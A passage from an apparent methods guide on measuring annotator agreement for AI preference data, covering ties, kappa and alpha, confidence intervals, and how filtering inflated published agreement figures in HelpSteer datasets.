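Krippendorff's alpha is the best default for preference labels because it suits most study designs. Cohen's kappa is fine when two annotators have both labelled every item. Percentage agreement belongs in every report because it is the only one of the three that readers can grasp intuitively.

### How to treat ties

Analysts treat ties in at least four ways. They can count "tie" as a separate category, give half credit when one annotator says "tie" and the other names a winner, place ties at the midpoint between A and B, or drop every pair that either annotator called a tie. For the worked table, the results are:

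| Treatment of ties | Pairs used | Agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate category | 100 | 60% | 36% | 0.38 |
| Half credit | 100 | 74% | 53% | 0.44 |
| Midpoint, quadratic weights | 100 | 80% | 61% | 0.49 |
| Dropped | 65 | 80% | 51% | 0.59 |

The midpoint row uses the quadratic weighting described above, so a near miss gets three-quarters credit. Its 80% matches the last row's figure only by coincidence.

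Dropping ties removes 35 pairs, of which the annotators had agreed on only 8. They agreed on 52 of the remaining 65, or 80%. Expected agreement also rises, from 36% to 51%, because there are now two labels instead of three. Kappa corrects for that and still increases from 0.38 to 0.59, because the analysis now leaves out most of the disagreements.

The 80% figure is correct, but it only measures how often two annotators pick the same response when both pick one. It doesn't measure how well they agree on which pairs are close. A collector who wants to know how often annotators contradict each other can also use the full table, where they named opposite winners in 13 of 100 pairs.

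The first three rows and the last are not comparable with the agreement in a forced-choice dataset. If these annotators had been forced to guess instead of marking ties, they would have matched on about half of the 35 dropped pairs. Agreement would then be about 70% and kappa 0.39. Anyone comparing a dataset that allowed ties with one that didn't should first break the ties at random in this way.

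Human votes on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for testing chatbots, show how large the effect is in real data. The 58 voters were mostly graduate students.

| | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people, first question | 63% | 81% |
| Agreement between people, follow-up question | 67% | 82% |
| Agreement expected from random answers | 33% | 50% |

For the first question, leaving out ties reduced the number of votes in the calculation from 721 to 479. About a third of the data disappeared, and agreement rose by 18 percentage points. The higher random baseline explains only part of the rise. Putting these baselines into the kappa formula gives 0.45 with ties and 0.62 without, a similar increase to the one in the worked table. (James lists this version of the formula, which assumes that every option is equally likely, as Bennett's S.)

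*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reports in its abstract that strong AI judges agree with people over 80% of the time, the same level as people with each other. Both figures exclude ties. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time on the first question when it compared responses directly, which still matches the level of agreement between people but is much lower than 80%. The voting page also included an instruction to use the tie button sparingly, and a page without it might well collect more ties.

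### Agreement between labels and scores

A reward model gives almost every response a slightly different score, so it practically never predicts a tie. The same problem arises when researchers compare automatic quality scores for machine translation with human ones. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, found that up to 53% of pairs of translations had tied human scores, mostly because neither translation contained an error.

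The standard statistic in that field, Kendall's tau, counts how often two sets of scores put a pair in the same order. None of its several existing versions gave an automatic score credit for correctly predicting a tie. Some ignored human ties but counted every tie in the automatic scores as a mistake. Under one such version, two systems that often gave equal scores could have improved their results greatly by breaking the ties at random.

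Other versions of tau allowed cheating. Tau can be undefined when all the scores in a group are equal, and evaluators left such groups out of the average, so a system could improve its result by giving equal scores to the translations that were hardest for it to rank. Deutsch and colleagues showed this by rounding one system's scores into a few coarse levels, which raised its correlation with the human scores by a large margin.

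They propose using plain accuracy, with ties as a possible right answer:

accuracy = (pairs in the same order + pairs tied in both) / all pairs

Percentage agreement can count ties as a separate category. A step called tie calibration makes this measure fair to systems that never give equal scores. The analyst tries different thresholds, treats any two scores closer than the threshold as tied, and keeps the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. The same method would let a collector compare a reward model with human labels that include ties.

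The accuracy figure needs a baseline. On the English-German data, calling every pair a tie scored 53.4%, and the best system scored only 60.5%. Deutsch and colleagues therefore also suggest reporting what share of the predicted ties are real and what share of the real ties the system finds. The threshold doesn't always carry over to new data. It was fairly stable for English-German, but for Chinese-English the best threshold for one year's data fitted the next year's badly. The researchers suspect this was because the tie rate had risen from 23% to 41%. A collector should recalibrate the threshold when the tie rate changes, and choose it on different pairs from the ones used to report a reward model's accuracy.

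### Why kappa depends on randomized order

Kappa corrects for each annotator's overall rates, but it can't correct for a bias that both apply to the same pairs. In the earlier example, two people with no preference both choose the response on the same side, say the right, 80% of the time. The analyst records which response they chose but not its side.

| Order of the responses | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
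|---|---|---|---|
| One model always on the right | 68% | 68% | 0 |
| Random for each pair, the same for both annotators | 68% | 50% | 0.36 |
| Random for each annotator separately | 50% | 50% | 0 |

In the middle row, each response is on the right half the time, so both annotators choose A and B equally often and expected agreement is 50%. But they see every pair in the same order and share the same habit, so kappa is 0.36, almost as high as in the worked table, although neither annotator prefers either response. Only a separate random order for each annotator removes this false agreement without tying one model to one side.

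If annotators see the responses in separately randomized orders and no one converts their "left" and "right" labels back to the responses, two annotators who agree perfectly will appear to agree about half the time. If their orders are exactly opposite, they will never appear to agree. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, interprets an alpha below 0 as systematic disagreement between annotators. In preference data, a clearly negative alpha is a good reason to check the conversion first.

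Kappa also depends on which response the analyst calls A. Suppose a new model's response is always A, two annotators each prefer it in 90% of pairs, and they agree on 82% of pairs. Expected agreement is also 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is 0. If the analyst instead decides at random, for each pair, which response to call A, the annotators' judgements stay the same, but each annotator now chooses A about half the time. Expected agreement falls to about 50%, and kappa rises to about 0.64.

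The kappa of 0 means that the annotators agree no more than chance would predict on which pairs are the exceptions where the old model did better. The 0.64 means that their choices of the better response match far more often than coin tosses would. Someone collecting training data usually needs the 0.64, because a reward model has to learn which response people prefer, and its input doesn't include which model wrote each one. The kappa of 0 is the figure needed for studying where the new model fails.

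### What counts as a good value

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common rule that a kappa above 0.6 is acceptable and one above 0.8 is strong. This is a poor standard for preference labels. When annotators use two options equally often, kappa is twice the agreement rate minus 1. The Bradley-Terry model predicts 61% agreement at a quality gap of 1, which gives a kappa of only 0.21. A gap of 2 gives 0.58 and a gap of 3 gives 0.82. A collector could reach 0.8 by using only pairs with an obvious winner, but a reward model often learns least from those pairs.

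A better comparison is with agreement on similar pairs judged in the same format. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, two annotators picked the same response 72.1% of the time, close to InstructGPT's 72.6%, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.421. A kappa near 0.42 is a more realistic expectation for chatbot responses than 0.8, though it could be much lower when the paired responses are more alike, even if the annotators judge them carefully.

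The result also depends on whether it describes one person's label or a combined one. The annotators in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* also graded responses from 0 to 4. Alpha for a single annotator's grade was 0.571, but the reliability of the panel's average grade was 0.802, because averaging removes part of each person's random error. A collector who trains on averages should report both the reliability of the averages and the agreement between individuals, and label each clearly.

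Kendall's W, which Zhao and colleagues used for the Chinese paintings, compares whole rankings. Five experts judged the same 612 pairs within each category of painting, with ties allowed, and the researchers turned each expert's choices into a ranking of 50 paintings. An expert's mistakes on single pairs partly cancel out in such a ranking, so the W of 0.795 doesn't mean that the experts' individual labels agreed that closely.

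### Confidence intervals

With only 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 70% for the 60% agreement in the worked table, and roughly 0.23 to 0.53 for kappa. With two options and 72% agreement, reducing kappa's margin of error to 0.1 requires about 310 pairs with two labels each.

These estimates assume that the pairs are independent, but often they aren't. If annotators compare four responses to each prompt, the six resulting pairs share responses and a topic, and a confusing prompt can cause disagreement on all six. Suppose 96 pairs come from 16 prompts. The margin of error on 60% agreement would be about 10 percentage points if the pairs were independent, and about 24 points if annotators either agreed on all six pairs from a prompt or disagreed on all six. Real data will fall between the two.

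Resampling whole prompts, a form of bootstrapping, takes this into account:

1. Draw prompts at random from the dataset, putting each one back after drawing it, until there are as many as in the original. Some prompts will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Include every pair and every label that belongs to each drawn prompt.
3. Calculate the agreement measure on this new dataset, including its expected agreement.
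4. Repeat at least 1,000 times.
5. Sort the results. The 95% interval runs from the value that 2.5% of the results fall below to the value that 2.5% exceed.

Each item in Lu and colleagues' test consisted of two related situations, so they similarly kept both together when resampling the items 5,000 times. When the annotators judged whether a remembered preference applied, kappa was 0.985, with an interval from 0.965 to 1.000.

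The accuracy of a confidence interval depends on how the software calculates it. In simulations by Zapf and colleagues, the standard formula for Fleiss' kappa gave intervals that missed the true value too often. Resampling whole items, with all their labels, gave intervals that contained it close to 95% of the time, especially with 200 items. For alpha, some programs instead draw individual combinations of labels and keep the expected disagreement fixed. When Zapf and colleagues tested this method on samples of 100 items, its 95% intervals typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time.

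A simple way to check how much the result depends on particular annotators is to leave out one at a time and recalculate agreement. Resampling prompts doesn't show this. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports an alpha between 0.554 and 0.581 whichever annotator is left out, so no single person was responsible for the result.

### A minimum reporting list

A published agreement figure for preference labels should come with at least the following:

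- The number of prompts, pairs and annotators, the number of labels per pair, and how the team chose the pairs that got more than one label.
- The exact answer options, any instruction about when to use "tie", and the share of labels that each option received, including skips.
- A table of one annotator's labels against another's, like the one at the start of this section. With many annotators, the table can combine every two labels on the same pair. Readers can then calculate the other measures themselves.
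- Percentage agreement with ties as a separate category. If there is also a figure without ties, the number of pairs that the analyst dropped.
- One chance-corrected measure under its full name, with the weights or definition of difference. "Kappa = 0.49" is not enough.
- A 95% confidence interval, and whether the analyst resampled prompts, pairs or single labels.
- Whether each annotator had a separate random order, and how the analyst decided which response to call A.
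- Whether anyone removed labels, annotators or pairs before calculating agreement, with the figure from before the removal.

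## How filtering changes published agreement figures

HelpSteer2-Preference, the dataset of comparisons on a six-grade scale, has three published agreement figures. Weighted kappa was 0.489 for the original labels. Wang and colleagues then kept only the three most similar labels for each pair and removed pairs where those three differed by more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.843. Removing pairs whose average label rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

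The first filtering step removed about 10% of the pairs, and the second removed 22% of the rest. That left 7,118 pairs, about 70% of the original set. The agreement figure of 0.878 is correct for these pairs, but it doesn't measure how well annotators agree on response pairs in general.

### One pair, worked by hand

Wang and colleagues give the example of a pair with the labels -3, -1, 2 and 3, an even split between the two responses.

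Of the four ways to choose three of these labels, the set -1, 2, 3 has the narrowest range, at four points, so the rule discards the -3. The set -3, -1, 2 spans five points, and the two sets that include both -3 and 3 span six. Four points is still over the limit of two, so the whole pair is discarded too. Without that limit, the average of the three remaining labels (1.33) would have rounded to 1, and an even split would have been recorded as a slight preference for response 2.

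Weighted kappa depends on the squared differences between labels on the same pair. With all four labels, these are 4, 25, 36, 9, 16 and 1, which average 15.2. Discarding the -3 leaves 9, 16 and 1, which average 8.7. Removing the pair excludes all of these differences from the calculation.

A fifth label can keep a pair like this in the data. Suppose five people grade the evenly matched basil pair, with the glass of water as response 1 and the ice cubes as response 2. Two want salad leaves and answer -3, while three want ice cubes and answer 2. The three most similar labels are 2, 2 and 2, so the pair stays in and looks unanimous. The limit on spread can never remove a pair with five labels on this scale, because at least three of them must favour the same response, and labels favouring the same response are at most two points apart.

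The final step removes pairs whose three labels lie within two points of each other and have an average that rounds to zero. These labels must be a mixture of -1 and 1, which means all three annotators answered "slightly better" but disagreed about which response was better. After this step, the remaining labels on each pair all favour the same response, so the 0.878 measures only how similarly annotators graded the strength of that preference.

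### Why random labels can pass the filter

Keeping the most similar labels raises agreement even if the labels are worthless. Suppose five annotators each choose A or B by flipping a coin. At least three always match, so keeping three matching labels for each item gives 100% agreement and a kappa of 1, compared with 50% and 0 for the raw labels.

The effect is weaker with fewer annotators because there are fewer labels to discard. Four annotators choosing at random between two responses split evenly 37.5% of the time, and any three labels from an even split include a mismatch. Agreement among the selected labels averages 75%, which gives a kappa of 0.5. With three annotators, no labels can be discarded, and kappa stays at 0.

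A graded scale also weakens the effect, because three labels can favour the same response but differ in strength. If five annotators choose at random among the six grades, the three most similar labels have a weighted kappa of about 0.89 instead of 1.

Removing pairs can produce high agreement even with three or four labels. The following table shows what would happen if annotators chose grades at random and a collector applied all the HelpSteer2-Preference rules.

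| Random labels per pair | Pairs that remain | Weighted kappa of the remaining labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 0.86 |
| 4 | About 62% | 0.87–0.88 |
| 5 | At least 93% | 0.89–0.90 |

These values use the numerical distance between grades, so -1 and 1 are two points apart. Software that treats the six grades as evenly spaced gives 0.77 to 0.84.

The real labels were clearly not random, since random labels would have had a raw kappa of about 0. Filtering also kept 70% of the pairs, but it would have kept only about 40% with random labels if about a fifth of the pairs had five labels and the rest had three. That mixture would fit the average of 3.41 annotators per sample in the accompanying HelpSteer2 ratings. Random labels could have produced a filtered kappa close to 0.878, so the raw kappa and the survival rate are better evidence of real agreement.

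Even the raw agreement figure partly reflects the guidelines. Annotators were instructed to prefer the shorter of two responses if they considered them otherwise tied. Two annotators who see no other difference will therefore agree if they both follow this rule.

### HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3-Preference

Agreement on helpfulness in the HelpSteer2 ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 and then to 0.791. The first increase has several possible causes. Wang and colleagues worked with their vendor to clarify how the guidelines applied to unusual cases, which may have helped annotators agree. But they also kept only the three labels that agreed most, and the vendor removed work by annotators whom it didn't trust or who consistently disagreed with others. The published figures don't separate these effects.

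Responses received extra labels only when annotators disagreed about their helpfulness, so keeping the three closest labels mainly affected the disputed responses. Together, the vendor and the researchers excluded about half of all annotations.

The second increase is easier to interpret because the final filter used only disagreement about helpfulness. Agreement rose by 0.085 on helpfulness, 0.078 on correctness and 0.041 on coherence, but only by about 0.01 on complexity and verbosity. Correctness and coherence were also the qualities most closely correlated with helpfulness (0.94 and 0.50, against 0.18 for complexity and 0.06 for verbosity). The filter therefore seems mostly to have removed responses whose helpfulness was in dispute. Removing mainly careless work should have raised agreement noticeably on all five qualities, since someone who doesn't read the responses will rate every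 quality unreliably.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for a larger dataset with more specialist annotators. They attribute this agreement to strict recruitment, quality control, and the removal of outlying labels and pairs with large disagreements. The main text gives no figure before filtering, so readers can't tell how much each of these contributed.

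HelpSteer3-Preference compares its kappa of 0.890 with the 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference, but the two figures may not be comparable. Its table lists HelpSteer2-Preference with 9,125 pairs, which is the count before pairs that averaged zero were removed, and the kappa at that stage was 0.843. HelpSteer3-Preference includes such pairs in its analysis, so 0.843 is probably the fairer comparison.

For the same amount of disagreement between annotators, kappa is also higher when strong preferences are common, because the disagreement expected by chance is larger. In HelpSteer3-Preference, kappa was 0.896 for general prompts and 0.857 for multilingual ones, where annotators more often answered "slightly better". A rough calculation from the published spread of preferences suggests that labels on the same pair differed by about the same amount in both groups, so the multilingual annotators may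 have been just as consistent.

### Comparing published figures

All the figures in this table are quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa.

| Dataset and stage | Kappa | Raw or filtered |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 helpfulness ratings, initial collection | 0.465 | Raw |
| HelpSteer2 helpfulness ratings, after changes to guidelines and selection of labels | 0.706 | Filtered |
| HelpSteer2 helpfulness ratings, final | 0.791 | Filtered |
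| HelpSteer2, all annotations | 0.389 | Raw |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, all labels | 0.489 | Raw |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, after selecting labels and limiting spread | 0.843 | Filtered |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, final | 0.878 | Filtered |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 0.890 | Filtered |
| MultiPref | 0.268 | Raw |

MultiPref's raw agreement figure, 0.268, is much closer to HelpSteer2-Preference's raw figure, 0.489, than to its final one. Comparing 0.268 with the final figure could therefore give readers too low an opinion of MultiPref's annotators. Differences in the prompts, responses and answer options could also explain part of the gap between the raw figures; for example, MultiPref allowed ties.

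Zhang and colleagues calculated both the MultiPref figure and the 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The 0.389 apparently measures agreement on the difference between two responses' ratings, whereas the 0.465 measures agreement on single ratings. A difference contains the errors in both ratings, so agreement on it can be lower even with the same annotators.

Earlier projects usually reported percentages, which could also depend on selection because some teams chose annotators partly for agreement. InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement rate came from screened annotators, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that agreement with the researchers' own labels was one of the screening criteria. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group without screening, and its members agreed with each other more often (77.3%), so selecting annotators who agree with researchers doesn't necessarily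 make them agree more with each other.

For the HH-RLHF dataset, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic judged crowdworkers mainly on how varied and sophisticated their conversations with the model were, and didn't filter them on agreement. Crowdworkers and Anthropic researchers agreed about 63% of the time. InstructGPT's 72.6% isn't comparable because it measures agreement among annotators. The 77% agreement between annotators and researchers in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* is a closer match, but it excludes comparisons where either person expressed indifference.

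### What filtering gains and what it loses

Filtering can improve training data, even though it makes the agreement figure less informative. Some labels are mistakes, and a reward model learns from those too. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the reward model trained on filtered data scored 93.7 on RewardBench, a test of whether models score the better of two responses higher. The score was 92.7 when Wang and colleagues put back the pairs whose labels were widely spread, and 92.3 when they also used all the labels for each pair instead of the three most similar.

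The differences are small, and the team used scores on the same test to choose which saved version of each model to report. RewardBench also assumes that every pair has a correct winner, so it can't show whether filtering made the model worse at recognising disputed pairs. The team didn't restore the pairs that averaged zero, so the experiment provides no evidence for that part of the filtering.

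Filtering mainly removes close and contested pairs. When Zhang and colleagues restored the annotations that the public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out, they found that annotators had diverging preferences on 24% of pairs. On 15% of all pairs, at least one annotator clearly preferred one response and at least one clearly preferred the other. Many of these disagreements seem to reflect real differences in what people want, and removing them makes users look more alike than they are. The 352 pairs that Wang and colleagues set aside for validation went through the same filter, so accuracy on them may be higher than on ordinary pairs.

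Removing whole annotators for low agreement carries a similar risk. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, using two datasets where other quality checks had already identified careless or dishonest annotators. They ranked annotators by their average kappa with everyone else and removed those at the bottom. On judgements of harmful language, removing the lowest 2–4% separated the careless or dishonest annotators from the rest slightly better than removing nobody. On a survey of crowdworkers' opinions, removal never helped.

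Most of the unreliable workers gave answers similar to everyone else's. The unreliable workers who stood out tended to repeat one answer rather than answer at random. Someone who always gives the most common answer can have fairly high agreement, while an honest person with unusual views has low agreement. Fleisig and colleagues found that filtering methods work best when they remove fewer than 5% of annotators. OpenAI's summarisation team reported that leaving out workers with poorer agreement didn't help.

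Filtering can raise agreement between annotators without changing any of their labels. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) had three people label the emotions in a novel, but one of them labelled only 184 of the 1,677 passages. When the researchers looked only at those 184, agreement between the other two rose from 0.38 to 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement. Neither had changed a label, so those passages must have been easier to agree on. The researchers therefore advise against treating a figure for a selected subset as a corrected version of the original.

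*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) recommends finding out why annotators disagree before filtering on agreement, ideally by inspecting the affected items by hand. If the guidelines are unclear, it is better to improve them than to discard the items.

### What to publish about filtering

Readers often can't tell what a team did. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in language-research papers. About 90% of the descriptions explained how the team recruited annotators, but many omitted the agreement value or how the team resolved disagreements. The 2023 survey of dataset papers found that 46% of the papers that needed to combine several annotators' labels didn't explain how they did it.

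A team that filters its preference labels should add the following to the basic details of any agreement figure:

- **Every stage.** Give the agreement, the number of pairs and how many of them had three, four or five labels, before filtering and after each rule, in the order the team applied them.
- **Guaranteed agreement.** If the filter leaves only pairs whose labels all favour the same response, say so.
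- **A random baseline.** Shuffle the raw labels across all the pairs, keeping the number on each pair the same. Apply the same filter and recalculate agreement. A filtered kappa of 0.88 means little if shuffled labels reach 0.86.
- **The removed data.** Publish all the individual labels, including the discarded ones, and mark which rule removed each. Zhang and colleagues could study the disagreements in HelpSteer2 only because its creators still had the original annotations and helped to release them.

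## Telling random error, lasting disagreement and indifference apart

Suppose 100 annotators each judge the same response pair under forced choice, and 50 pick each response. Half of them may firmly prefer response A and the other half response B, they may all see no difference and be guessing, or each may see a winner but might well pick the other response on another day. Collecting more labels helps average out random error, but it can't settle a firm disagreement, and it wastes money if nobody has a preference.

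*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that forced choices can't distinguish between random error, lasting disagreement and indifference if the collector doesn't know which labels came from the same person.

### Three explanations for one result

The proof starts from each annotator's lean, which is how often they would pick A minus how often they would pick B if they could judge the pair afresh many times. Someone who always picks A has a lean of 1, and someone who picks each response half the time has a lean of 0. Three quantities then describe the pair:

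- The average lean is the mean across all annotators, and its sign shows which response wins overall.
- Lasting disagreement is the variance of the lean between annotators. It is 0 if everyone has the same lean and 1 if half of them always pick A and half always pick B.
- Indifference is the share of judgements in which the annotator has no preference and would answer "tie" if the format allowed it.

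In the extreme version of each explanation, the 50–50 pair looks like this:

| | Random error | Two camps | Nobody cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average lean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lasting disagreement | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Indifference | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Result of forced choice | 50% A, 50% B | 50% A, 50% B | 50% A, 50% B |
| Annotators who repeat their answer when asked again | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Result if ties are allowed | 50% A, 50% B | 50% A, 50% B | 100% ties |

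The basil pair with salad leaves and ice cubes probably resembles the "two camps" column, and the pair with "trim" and "cut" probably resembles the "nobody cares" column.

A 70–30 result in favour of A is also ambiguous. Each person might pick A 70% of the time, which gives a lasting disagreement of 0. Or 70% of people might always pick A and 30% always pick B, which gives 0.84. Or 40% might always pick A while the other 60% have no preference and guess, which gives 0.24.

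Gathering more forced choices doesn't help tell random error, lasting disagreement and indifference apart, because all three explanations predict exactly the same data. Any rule for deciding between two of them will therefore be wrong at least half the time under one of them.

### How repeats reveal lasting disagreement

Asking the same people to judge the same pair again measures their self-agreement. Random error makes annotators disagree with themselves as well as with each other, whereas lasting disagreement only appears between people. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between the two disagreement rates is exactly half the lasting disagreement, so:

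lasting disagreement = 2 × (disagreement between annotators - disagreement of annotators with themselves)

If two annotators disagree 40% of the time and one annotator disagrees with their own earlier answer 30% of the time, lasting disagreement is 2 × (0.40 - 0.30) = 0.20.

An annotator with a lean of m, answering twice, gives two different answers with probability (1 - m²)/2. Averaged over annotators, this is (1 - the average of m²)/2. Two different annotators disagree with probability (1 - M²)/2, where M is the average lean. Subtracting the average for one annotator from the probability for two leaves (the average of m² - M²)/2, which is half the variance of the lean.

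A value of 0.20 shows that annotators differ from one another, but not necessarily that anybody prefers the less popular response. Rates of 40% and 30% would result if half the annotators picked A 95% of the time and the other half picked at random. The same rates would result if 85% of annotators leaned towards A and 15% towards B, with everyone picking their favourite 82% of the time.

The formula also works for averages over many pairs, as long as both rates come from the same pairs. Few studies collect both rates. In the three-day relabelling study in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants judged responses to their own past questions, so there was no second annotator to compare them with. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) has no repeat judgements by the same person. To keep memory from affecting its test of human consistency, the study showed each pair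 in one order to one person and in the reverse order to another. It concludes that even qualified annotators struggle to stay consistent on complex, high-quality responses, but this design also counts two people as inconsistent when they firmly want different things.

### What a tie option adds

Anyone collecting preference labels needs both repeated questions and a tie option to tell random error, lasting disagreement and indifference apart. Asking annotators the same question again can't separate random error from indifference, because they repeat their answer half the time in both cases. A tie option can separate those two, but it can't separate random error from lasting disagreement between two groups of annotators.

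One format can supply the data needed to tell random error, lasting disagreement and indifference apart if it allows ties and the same annotators judge each pair twice. The formula still works if opposite winners count as a full disagreement and a tie against a winner counts as a quarter of one, as in the quadratic weights for kappa. Saravanan and colleagues also show that repeated labels with ties can be used to find out whether the same people keep answering "tie" and whether their preferences lean differently from those of other annotators.

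### Where the assumptions can fail

The formula assumes that an annotator's second judgement doesn't depend on the first. Someone who remembers their first answer will tend to repeat it, which makes lasting disagreement look larger than it is. If annotators with a self-disagreement rate of 30% copied a fifth of their answers from memory, the measured rate would fall to 24% and the estimate of lasting disagreement would rise from 0.20 to 0.32.

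A long gap between the two judgements reduces this problem. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, annotators rated pairs a second time after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order. Their similarity ratings changed by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on average on a five-point scale, but preferences may well be less stable.

The proof also assumes that annotators with no preference are equally likely to choose either response. If their guesses are biased and the collector doesn't know by how much, the collector can't reliably infer even the average preference from forced choices.

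Personal habits can look like a split between two camps. Suppose nobody has a preference, but when unsure, half the annotators always pick the left-hand response and half always pick the right-hand one. If the order never changes, they will agree with themselves every time and with each other half the time, as two firm camps would. If every repeat reverses the order, they will contradict themselves every time and the formula will give -1, which is impossible for a variance. If the order is randomized for every showing, annotators will disagree with themselves and with each other 50% of the time, and the formula will correctly give 0.

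The tie rate measures indifference only if people use the tie button when they have no preference, which most people in the food tests didn't do. Showing annotators pairs of identical responses gives some idea of how far the tie rate understates indifference.

All of the paper's tests use simulated annotators who satisfy its assumptions. They confirm the mathematics, but provide no evidence about how people behave.

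### What annotators disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues looked for contested pairs in two real datasets. HelpSteer2 contains ratings instead of comparisons, so they counted a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a clear preference.

A pair counted as contested if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every label was a tie or a slight preference. Under this rule, 39% of MultiPref pairs were contested, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. But annotators clearly preferred opposite responses in only 11% of MultiPref pairs, compared with 15% in HelpSteer2.

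The rule leaves out many close pairs. If four annotators answer "tie", "tie", "A slightly better" and "B slightly better", the pair doesn't count as contested. The 39% therefore doesn't measure how often annotators find a pair too close to judge.

To find out why people disagreed, the researchers read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. Three of the researchers then independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their agreement on the exact set of causes was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

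| Cause | What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | Which reasonable reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether and how to use lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much knowledge to assume | 10% | 10% |
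| Safety | How to treat a request that may be unsafe | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | How much a mistake matters, or whether there is one | 14% | 24% |

The percentages add up to more than 100% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from annotators' individual tastes rather than their errors.

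The evidence for that conclusion is incomplete, however, because the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the responses, and no annotator judged a pair twice. When one response is much longer than the other, annotators may disagree because some always want detail and others never do, or because the same person wants detail one day and brevity the next. The table is good evidence of how the responses in contested pairs differ, but weaker evidence that the preferences are stable.

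Random error alone could also make annotators disagree on many pairs. Suppose four annotators share the same preference, but each picks the wrong response 12% of the time. Ignoring ties and preference strength, they would fail to agree unanimously on about 40% of pairs. Random error is a harder explanation to accept for pairs on which people clearly preferred opposite responses. Written reasons wouldn't settle which disagreements are errors, since participants in Wu's swapped-choice experiment readily justified responses they had rejected.

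### How reward models score contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues also trained Bradley-Terry reward models on each dataset, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They trained one version on the majority label for each pair and another on every individual label. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the response it scored higher, so 50% would mean no preference.

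| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Contested | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Contested, with clear preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

The models were less decisive on ties, so they had learned to recognise some close pairs. But they scored contested pairs about as decisively as pairs with an agreed winner. Training on all the labels lowered the models' confidence on all pairs without separating the contested pairs from those with an agreed winner.

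This failure differs from the one in the identifiability proof. A Bradley-Terry model trained on every label should assign a probability of about 50% to a pair that splits people evenly, whatever the reason for the split. These models failed to do so because they couldn't predict from the text which pairs would divide people.

A second test used the difference between a model's two scores to detect contested pairs. Given a random contested pair and a random uncontested pair, a useful model should usually give the contested pair the smaller difference. The models trained on majority labels did so 46% of the time on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

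To address this, the researchers trained a reward model that predicts each response's average score and how widely people's scores spread around it. They trained it to match the share of annotators who gave each label, including ties and slight preferences. Detection improved to 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, while accuracy at predicting preferences stayed about the same. Another version, which predicts how many people would give each rating from 1 to 5, reached 65% on HelpSteer2. These gains are modest, and the predicted spread still mixes lasting disagreement with random error because each annotator labelled each pair only once.

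AI judges also fail to tell contested pairs from pairs with an agreed winner. One judge named a winner in 74% of contested MultiPref pairs and 73% of pairs with an agreed winner, compared with 43% of pairs that most annotators called a tie. In a small check on another test, WildBench, a response that asked the user to clarify an ambiguous prompt lost in five of six cases. A model can therefore lose points for a reasonable policy that some users would prefer.

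### Should similar prompts get equal scores?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels don't express a preference at all. They looked at two datasets that use scores of up to 100. People score chatbot responses in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms. They compared the scores one person gave on similar prompts and counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent. That happened in 19.9% of 683 comparisons in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 in PluriHarms.

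The second figure is a poor measure of inconsistency because similar prompts don't always deserve equal scores. The PluriHarms comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts, which the researchers selected using an embedding similarity of at least 0.7. For four of those pairs, which account for 392 of the comparisons, the researchers expected one prompt to get a higher score. In one pair, the first prompt asks for a description of children tormenting a stray cat, and the second asks for days of abuse with details of the injuries. Someone who sensibly gave the second prompt 20 more points would count as inconsistent.

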